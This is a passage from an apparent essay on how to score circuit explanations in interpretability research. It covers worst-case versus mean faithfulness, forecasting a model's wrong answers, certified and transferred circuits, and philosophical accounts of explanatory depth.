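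For the same reason, activations from a prompt with another place and object should do no extra harm, but they raise the mean from 0.59 to 5.15. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice was "them", which would suit the replacement prompts, such as one in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. The parts outside the circuit therefore carried information that the explanation leaves out. This comparison changes the replacement value but not the input, so the higher mean is an example of the sensitivity to ablation methods that Miller and colleagues reported.

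The greater-than circuit performs much better. Even under free pairing, its top answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases. Its errors are largest when the starting year is high and the replacement year is low, because few answers are then allowed for one prompt and nearly all for the other.

Whether to score by the mean or the worst case depends on the claim. The mean is enough for a claim that a circuit accounts for a behaviour on typical prompts. Madsen and colleagues require every forecast to fall within a tolerance, which calls for the worst case. Sampling can never establish the worst case, but it can bound a percentile. If an evaluator draws 1,282 independent pairs and takes the value 96% of the way up the sorted list, that value is at least as large as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. A failure confined to one prompt in a million would probably not appear in such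 a sample. The worst case also depends on which prompts the evaluator included, and eight objects is a small set. The pattern in the failures may be the most useful result of the search, because it shows where the explanation's range of invariance ends.

### Forecasting wrong answers

An explanation that holds only on some inputs can still be useful if someone can tell which ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal variables to forecast whether a language model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the variables. They worked with five tasks:

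- indirect object identification;
- PriceTag, in which the model says whether a price falls between two bounds;
- the questions about cities and other entities from the RAVEL benchmark;
- MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam;
- UnlearnHP, an instruction-following task.

Each task had one ordinary setting and several shifted ones. Some shifts changed a detail that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Others changed the content, for example by using names from another language. The shifts lowered the model's accuracy.

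The simplest baseline was the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer. Another was a probe that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by reading activations at a conventional place, such as the last layer at the last token, whether or not the model uses them for the task. Against these, Huang and colleagues set two methods that start from a known causal model and its location in the network. Value probing reads off the value of a causal variable and treats activations close to the boundary between two values as a sign of trouble. Counterfactual simulation, the more successful method, works as follows:

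1. On ordinary inputs that the model gets right, distributed alignment search finds the directions that hold a variable, such as whether the item costs more than the lower bound.
2. The researcher runs the model on a new input and records its answer and its activations along those directions.
3. They insert these activations into the model's runs on several of the ordinary inputs.
4. They measure how strongly the model now gives the answer it gave on the new input, and average over the ordinary inputs.

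A high average means that the variable determines the answer regardless of the rest of the prompt, as the causal model says it should. A low average suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. The method needs correctness labels for the ordinary inputs but not for the shifted ones.

Huang and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The causal methods did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better on ordinary inputs. On shifted inputs, the causal methods did significantly better than the baselines, and counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

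This is a harder test than a high IIA on held-out pairs, because the directions had to be informative about inputs that played no part in the search. The result also favors the causal analysis over flexible fitting, since the probes could learn from any pattern in their activations and still transferred less well. Huang and colleagues in effect predict, one input at a time, where an explanation's range of invariance ends. Li and colleagues' classifier for buckets of inputs has a similar purpose.

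Counterfactual simulation can detect that the model has abandoned the mechanism, but it may miss a wrong value that enters a working mechanism, because it compares the swapped outputs with the model's own answer, right or wrong. If the model misreads a price of 5 lira as 50 and then compares 50 with the bounds correctly, the variable will determine the answer every time and the method will forecast a correct answer. When the method does forecast a wrong answer, it doesn't predict what the model will say instead, which a full explanation should do.

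### Shifted images

The circuit itself can depend on the examples a researcher happens to use in the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a guarantee against this. Most of their experiments concern networks that classify photographs, where a circuit is the set of channels, or feature detectors, that the network needs to recognise one class, such as the African crocodile. They start from 50 example images, delete each with probability p and run an existing search on whatever remains. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep only the components for which the results show, with high confidence, that a search on such a subset would include them more than a fraction τ of the time. The guarantee is that the kept components stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r of the example images, where

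r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the circuit is safe against one changed image. The guarantee covers the search but not how the circuit will do on new kinds of image. Anani and colleagues tested that separately by ablating everything outside each circuit. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier. The ordinary circuits come from the same search without the repeated deletions.

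| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the source of the examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the network's categories | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

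The certified circuits are highly accurate on changed inputs, but they explain the network poorly, and they do worst where their accuracy exceeds the network's by the most. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and its circuit 94%, so the circuit must mispredict the network's answer on at least 87% of the images.

The test's design helps explain the gap. Anani and colleagues score each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would get 100%. Ablating the other channels removes much of the evidence for other classes, and they observe that larger circuits lose accuracy as competing features return. The scores are also generous because Anani and colleagues report the best circuit size for each image set and compute the ImageNet score on the same images they used to find the circuits. The advantage over ordinary circuits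 depends on the network, and on a vision transformer the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

In a second test, which bears more directly on explanation, Anani and colleagues reran the search on each shifted image set and measured the new circuit's overlap with the original as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Certified circuits generally overlapped more, and their overlap varied less from class to class. The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely for both methods. They suggest that the circuits for some classes reorganise when the image shows something outside the network's categories. Unlike accuracy, overlap doesn't increase just because a circuit outperforms the network. However, dropping every borderline component should increase overlap almost by design, and the same components could serve different functions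 on different images.

They also tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences with a distracting clause in the middle. On these sentences, the certified circuit reached its best accuracy with 49% of the model's connections, compared with 13% on ordinary sentences.

### Transfer to another model

All of these tests keep the network and change what goes into it. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, change the network. They score how much each attention head and MLP matters in a small model, then train a matrix that converts those scores into a weight m between 0 and 1 for each component of a larger model. To test the weights, they run the larger model on a corrupted prompt and set each component's activation to

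m × (activation on the clean prompt) + (1 − m) × (activation on the corrupted prompt)

Training adjusts the matrix until the larger model gives nearly its ordinary output in this mixed state, and a penalty keeps the weights small. The score is the integrated circuit performance ratio, which is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

The method works best from Llama 3 1B to Llama 3 3B. When Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, the transferred circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained matrix. Other pairs of models did much worse. The table shows the best transferred result for each pair on the multiple-choice task. The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained matrix and the direct search the transfer closes.

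| Small model to larger model | Untrained matrix | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

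Shao and colleagues instead divide the transferred score by the direct score, which gives 27.8% for the first Qwen pair. An untrained matrix would get 23% on that measure, so very little of the Qwen circuits seems to have transferred.

Even a complete success would widen only the explanation's scope. A researcher can't learn what Llama 3 1B does when both names repeat by finding a similar circuit in Llama 3 3B. Running Llama 3 1B on DoubleIO prompts would answer that question and test the explanation's range of invariance.

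Generalising to new tasks or inputs is easy to confuse with generalising to new models, because papers use the word "generalise" for both and often measure them with the same faithfulness score. In Shao and colleagues' test on a left-out task, the method had already trained on interventions in the larger model for all the other tasks. Only the task was new, but they call the test "zero-shot", which might suggest that the model was new too. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions behind it, then state the conditions under which the conclusion transfers. In their refusal example, an experiment may show that changing certain activations changes how often a model refuses, but this does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on the same model. A claim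 that the same activations control refusal in a different model would need separate evidence, which would still leave the question about jailbreaks open.

Comparing models could deepen an explanation if the explanation had a variable for whatever differs between them, as Newton's laws do for planets. For example, an explanation of a circuit might use the number of layers to predict how the circuit changes as layers are added. Shao and colleagues' matrix has no such variable. They fit a new matrix for each pair of models, so it can't be used to predict results for a third.

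## Whether the score measures explanatory depth

A circuit explanation could pass tests on new prompts, new sites and new replacement values and still be shallow, if depth isn't the number of correct predictions. Hitchcock and Woodward rank explanations by the what-if questions they can answer, which suggests measuring depth by counting correct predictions. Philosophers have raised several objections to their account, most of which also apply to circuit explanations.

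### What counts as one question

What-if questions have no natural unit, so an explanation's score depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose one explanation of GPT-2 small correctly predicts the effect of ablating each of the model's 144 heads but is wrong about every changed prompt. Another is wrong about every head but right about three types of change to the prompt (a second "Mary", a third "Mary" and a distracting clause). If each head and each type of change counts as one question, the first explanation scores 144 out of 147, or 98%. If the evaluator writes 1,000 sentences for each type of change and counts every sentence, the first explanation scores 144 out of 3,144, or 5%, and the second now scores higher.

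The theory of depth gives no weights for ranking every pair of explanations. Woodward accepts that comparing ranges of invariance "obviously yields only a partial ordering" (quoted in Imbert (2013), *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*). Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) point out in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that when two ranges overlap only in part, a comparison may be impossible unless someone can measure the number and importance of the circumstances in each. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) mentions two things one could compare, the size of the ranges and the accuracy of the explanations within them. A rule that is exact over a short range is more accurate than a rough rule that holds over a long one, but its range is smaller.

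An average hides this, because any two averages can be put in order. Part of the order is still sound, however. Write the score as

S(E) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cₖ is 1 if explanation E is right on question k and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. If E is right wherever a rival F is right, and on at least one more question, then E scores higher whatever the weights. If each is right somewhere the other is wrong, an evaluator can put either on top by giving one of those questions nearly all the weight. The rankings that hold under every set of weights are therefore the ones that Hitchcock and Woodward's containment test would give for the questions asked. In the toy network with two redundant hidden units, neither wrong account contained the other, which is why a change in the ablation probability could reverse their order.

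Woodward's account allows some interventions to count more than others. He prefers generalizations that survive a "larger and more important" set of changes, and importance can depend on the researcher's goal. Someone who plans to remove heads from a model has good reason to give ablations most of the weight, and their score then measures how useful the explanation is for that goal.

### Copies and empty variables

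A copy of the network correctly predicts the result of every intervention on it. If the score measures explanatory depth and doesn't penalize size, then no explanation can be deeper than the copy.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises the following objection to interventionism in general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Brad Weslake. If interventionism counts an account of a car's engine as deeper than the rule linking pedal and speed, it also counts an account of every atom in the engine as deeper still. Explanations in biology or economics would then always be inferior to explanations in physics.

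Woodward's defence of simpler explanations relied on proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just specific enough for its effect. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red is shown a scarlet card, and pecks. "The card was red" seems a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", since any red would have done. Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, as Woodward words it, does not favour either:

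1. Let the lower-level explanation contrast scarlet with cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, which is all that proportionality demands.
2. Add the requirement that the cause cover every way in which the effect could come about. Red now beats scarlet. But the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so "red card, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" beats red.
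3. Add a preference for causes that depend on few background conditions. Someone can write those conditions into the cause, until the explanation is that the pigeon was in one of the complete circumstances in which it would peck. That is correct in every case and explains almost nothing.

The third step has a counterpart in interpretability. A causal model can have a single variable, "the name the network is about to output", aligned with the whole activation vector at the last token after the final layer. Every swap then has the predicted result, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, the same as the copy's.

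Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to the freedom that interventionists allow in choosing variables, which need only be able to take two values. Unlimited alignment maps give researchers the same freedom. As a remedy, she considers admitting only variables that pick out natural properties, but she is wary of this because it comes close to copying whatever variables scientists already use. She also considers the philosopher John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that we can actually manipulate. This would exclude very little in a neural network, where a researcher can set any activation to any value.

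Woodward's later reply to the objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, is that a coarse variable can screen off the details beneath it. Let l and l′ be two detailed states of a system, H the coarse variable and Y the outcome. H screens off the detail if

H(l) = H(l′) implies Y(l) = Y(l′)

Two samples of gas with the same temperature and pressure will behave in almost the same way, wherever their individual molecules are. When the details make no difference to an outcome Y once the coarse variables are fixed, the detailed explanation can't answer any question about Y that the coarse one can't. Causal scrubbing tests this condition directly in a network by swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

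On this reply, the coarse explanation is only as good as the copy, because both can then be used to answer the same questions about Y. The coarse value may also screen off the exact value only within a certain range. In the earlier example of a hidden unit that was always 4 or 6, "low" and "high" screened off the exact value under every interchange. But when the unit was set to zero, one of the two networks output "yes" for a low value for the first time.

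Ranking the coarse explanation higher requires treating detail as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Strevens removes every premise that an explanation can do without. If the question is only whether a window broke, the explanation omits the exact pattern of the cracks. Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the problem with excess detail using Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map on a scale of a mile to the mile, which is complete but useless. Weslake instead holds that a higher-level explanation can be deeper because it would apply to more possible systems, which Hitchcock and Woodward would call scope. Thermodynamics, for instance, would still hold in a world whose molecules followed different laws.

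An evaluator could penalize larger circuits by subtracting λ from the score for every head. For the indirect object task, Asiaee found that three heads recovered 0.964 of the logit difference and thirteen recovered 0.972. A copy of the whole network has 144 heads and scores 1 by definition.

| Charge per head | Highest score after the charge |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.0002 | Copy of the network |
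| Between about 0.0002 and 0.0008 | Thirteen heads |
| Above 0.0008 | Three heads |

A small penalty for complexity is enough to keep a full copy of the model from scoring highest, but the size of the penalty then determines which circuit ranks as deepest. The evaluator also has to decide whether to measure complexity by the number of heads, the number of connections or the length of a written description, so complexity, like interventions, has no natural unit.

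### Lists of correct answers

A long enough list of interventions and their results would also get a perfect score. Woodward's definition of explanation does not clearly exclude such a list, because it requires a general relationship between cause and effect, E = f(C), and a table of causes and effects is one way to write down f. The definition also requires the relationship to hold under at least one intervention that tests it. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) draws on this definition to argue that what-if answers explain little without such a relationship.

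A rule covers cases that nobody has listed. In the toy network, if each of the two hidden units can be left alone, forced on or forced off, there are 72 what-if questions. A list of the answers needs 72 rows, but the rule for the output, h₁ OR h₂ OR c, covers them all. With 20 such units, the list would need about 28 billion rows and the rule only 18 more terms.

Sticker uses this difference as a test. A curve fitted to data reproduces that data but predicts reliably only within the range the data covers. Someone who has found a real regularity can predict the effects of changes they didn't use to find it. Held-out family tests apply the same standard to circuits. A list compiled from ablations has no rows for changed prompts, so it fails when an evaluator changes a prompt.

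These tests can still fail to detect a list that someone has extended to the new family, or a trained predictor such as Tomaszewski's, which contained no description of the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares such predictions to an oracle's. People may believe an oracle because it has usually been right, but it gives them no reason based on the subject itself. A held-out score is the same kind of track record. It is good evidence that an explanation is correct, but an oracle could earn the same score.

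Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the missing ingredient is compression. On their view, we understand a set of observations when we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. The toy network's rule is such a description, unlike the list. But they admit that a zip file is also a compressed description, and reading one does not obviously help anybody understand its contents. They therefore count only compressions that help people understand, and neither accuracy nor length can measure whether a compression does that.

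### Changes that leave the outcome alone

Imbert accepts that explanations answer what-if questions, but thinks Woodward counts the wrong ones. His example is Kepler's law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation starts from the general theorem that the rate of change of a system's angular momentum equals the torque that outside forces exert on it. Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun, so it exerts no torque about the sun, and the planet's angular momentum is constant. The rate at which the line sweeps out area is therefore constant too.

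The other explanation is Newton's, which treats the orbit as a series of short steps around the sun, S:

1. The planet moves from A to B in one step. If no force acted on it, it would move the same distance in the same direction in the next step, from B to c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas.
2. The sun's pull at B moves the planet parallel to the line BS, so it arrives at C instead of c.
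3. The triangles SBc and SBC share the side SB, and c and C are equally far from the line through S and B. Their areas are therefore equal, and so the areas of SAB and SBC are equal too.

This argument doesn't depend on the strength of the pull. The areas would still be equal if gravity were stronger, if it changed over time, or if Newton's second law gave the wrong size for the acceleration, as long as the pull pointed at the sun. The explanation from angular momentum uses the whole of the second law, so we can also use it to work out how the areas would change if a sideways force acted or another body joined the system. Each explanation covers cases that the other doesn't, so neither is deeper by Woodward's standard.

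Imbert considers Newton's explanation deeper because it leaves out physics that has no bearing on why the areas are equal. He proposes to measure depth by the range of circumstances in which an explanation shows that the outcome would still occur. The two standards conflict, because an explanation needs more physics to cover changes in the outcome, but shows that the outcome would still occur in more circumstances when it assumes less. By Imbert's standard alone, the best explanation of a fact would be the fact itself, and he does not offer the standard as a complete theory.

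Faithfulness tests whether a model would still behave the same way if the components outside the circuit were changed. A three-head circuit implies that GPT-2 small would still pick the right name if the other 141 heads lost their information, while a 26-head circuit implies this for only 118 heads. If the three heads are among the 26 and both predictions are true, the smaller circuit is deeper by Imbert's standard, without any need to set a penalty per head. The predictions have to hold for more than one replacement value, though. Two of Senthil Kumar's docstring circuits scored zero when he replaced the missing activations with averages, so their predictions held only under a narrower set of changes.

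Interchange tests are closer to Woodward's standard when the evaluator picks swaps that should change the answer. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged test would-still questions, and the RAVEL benchmark's Disentangle score weights the two types equally. Imbert thinks the right emphasis depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to control a car needs to know how its path will change, while someone hoping to see the green flash that sometimes appears at sunset needs to know which conditions don't matter. He concludes that Woodward's criterion picks out explanations that are useful for control, which are not always the deep ones. Similarly, someone trying to steer a model needs to know how its output will change, while someone asking whether it would refuse a request however it was worded needs would-still answers.

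### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues find two virtues in stability, the tendency of a causal claim to hold as background conditions vary. The first is breadth, or holding in more cases. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs) by causing thrombosis, but so can smoking. "Thrombosis causes pulmonary embolism" therefore holds in every case where "pregnancy causes pulmonary embolism" holds, and in others too. The second is guidance, which a claim provides by stating the conditions it depends on. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of the same patients, but a doctor can identify those patients only from the second claim.

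They argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's theory of depth rewards only guidance. Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's because they make the planet's mass explicit. Another interventionist theory, by Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, rewards only breadth.

A score averaged over many inputs and background conditions mostly measures breadth. Suppose the rule "the model outputs the name that occurs once" correctly predicts GPT-2 small's output on 80 prompts that repeat one name but gives no usable answer on 20 that repeat both. It scores 80%. Adding the words "on prompts that repeat exactly one name" tells a reader when the rule applies, but the score is still 80% if a missing prediction counts as a mistake. If the evaluator leaves out questions that the explanation does not cover, the score rises to 100%, but an explanation that covers a single sentence could also get 100%. Reporting both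 the share of questions covered and the accuracy on those avoids the problem.

Guidance about where an explanation fails raises an ordinary score only if the explanation also predicts what happens when the relevant condition changes, and the evaluator tests that change. For example, an explanation with a variable for how often each name occurs could get all 100 prompts right. Otherwise, guidance needs a separate test. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which inputs an explanation works on, and Huang and colleagues forecast wrong answers. Both methods test guidance by measuring how well someone can tell in advance where the explanation will fail.

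Breadth and guidance can also conflict. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, but cures some patients with another variant and harms other patients with that variant. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the cures, but restricting the claim to the first variant makes it safer to act on. Which claim is better depends on whether the doctor cares more about avoiding missed cures or avoiding harm.

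### Standards from within interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's activations over some set of inputs. They contrast this with the behavioural faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured, which requires only that the outputs agree. The single-variable model of "the name the network is about to output" would do badly on explanatory faithfulness, since it gives no values for earlier layers.

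However, this standard covers only ordinary runs, so an account can meet it and still mispredict an intervention. For example, take the wrong account of the toy network in which only h₁ and c affect the output, and add that h₂ equals a AND b but has no effect. This account gives the right values for both hidden units and the output on every input, so its explanatory faithfulness is perfect, but it gives the wrong result for ablating h₁. Matching activations therefore does not replace testing interventions, though the two tests together exclude more accounts than either does alone.

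Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think there is a single target, which they call the ur-explanation. It is an idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue in an appendix that it is unique. The many perfect explanations found for one small XOR network do not directly refute this, because they show only that the tests used could not distinguish between them. But a unique target would be of little use if no experiment could identify it. The project also assumes the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms which networks learn when they generalise. If that is false for some network, an explanation could be correct and pass every test without helping its readers understand the network.

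Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, discusses what else makes an explanation good and compares interpretability methods by a list of explanatory virtues, including simplicity, fruitfulness (leading to new findings) and being hard to vary (no detail can be changed without spoiling the explanation). A network's own computation graph is a valid explanation by the paper's definition, but it isn't the compact one researchers want. Held-out tests give some evidence of fruitfulness, and comparing rival explanations gives some evidence of how hard each is to vary. Simplicity again needs a separate measure.

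Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a rather different proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which sets out the steps between an experimental result and a claim about a mechanism. They say researchers should ask whether they are looking at the right kind of object (such as a neuron or a circuit), whether the network uses the information found in it, what job the component does, how the components' jobs fit together, and what stays the same under other conditions. At every step, researchers should also ask how much the answer depends on the method of measurement.

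Much of their argument concerns the difference between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Hu and colleagues illustrate how to show the latter with a study of mice preparing to move, in which both halves of the brain hold a signal for the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side could therefore maintain the signal and restore the other, which no test of one side alone could have shown. The same pair of interventions resolved the same question about the toy network's hidden units.

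They also ask researchers to predict, from the job they think a component does, which quantities should change and which should stay roughly the same. This lets an ordinary experiment address Imbert's would-still questions. But they do not say how to combine the results, and it is hard to see how one number could distinguish the answers to their different questions.

### One score or a profile

An evaluator could instead report a profile, with a separate score for each intervention family. Taken together, several teams' experimental results for the indirect-object circuit already amount to such a profile.

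| Intervention family | Result |
|---|---|
| Average activations everywhere outside the circuit | 87% of the logit difference remains |
| Activations from any other prompt of the task outside the circuit | Mean divergence from the model rises to 5.15, from 0.59 with matched prompts |
| Worst-case removal of the circuit's own heads | Circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, out of an original 3.56 |
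| "Mary" twice in the prompt | Circuit's logit difference is 1.29 times the model's |
| "Mary" three times | 2.59 times the model's |

A single score would require converting a percentage, a divergence and two ratios into the same unit and then choosing weights. The profile shows where the circuit does well without either step. It also shows that the circuit falls short of the model on ordinary prompts and overshoots it when "Mary" is repeated.

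An average can also hide differences between explanations. One that scores 0.9 on three families and 0.1 on a fourth has the same average, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 on all four. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer a causal relationship that holds throughout a population to one that is equally strong on average but holds strongly in some groups and not at all in others. A researcher whose work involves only the first three families might reasonably prefer the first explanation. But if the fourth family is the only one that wasn't used to find that explanation, the 0.1 is the most informative of its four scores.

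The pattern of an explanation's failures can be a clue to what is wrong with it. Sticker notes that defective descriptions fail in different ways. A fitted curve breaks down beyond its data, while an overcomplicated statistical model may break when someone collects the same kind of data under different conditions. Similarly, a circuit that fails only under mean ablation may depend on a replacement value that its discoverer used, and one that fails only on new names may have an overfitted alignment map. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) notes that a model may fail to recall a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt was badly worded, and that a good account of the mechanism should tell these failures apart. The paper also recommends testing explanations on the varied prompts of ordinary users as well as in controlled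 experiments, which would add another row.

A profile has drawbacks too. Readers often cannot tell from it which of two explanations is better, unless one does at least as well on every row and better on some. They have to weight the rows themselves, and may do so carelessly. An evaluator could also try twenty families and report only the five that came out well, so the list of families should be fixed before the tests and should mark any that helped to find the explanation. A profile alone does not answer the objections about copies and lists, since both would score perfectly on every row. Adding rows for the explanation's size and the share of questions it covers would at least show that the copy has 144 heads, without anyone having to decide how much to penalize them.

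Families are no easier to count than questions, because someone has to decide whether mean ablation and resampled ablation are one family or two. This decision distorts an average more than a profile that lists each family's score. If an explanation scores 0.9 on ablations and 0.1 on changed prompts, the average is 0.5. Splitting ablations into two families, each scoring 0.9, raises the average to 0.63 but only adds another row of 0.9 to the profile.
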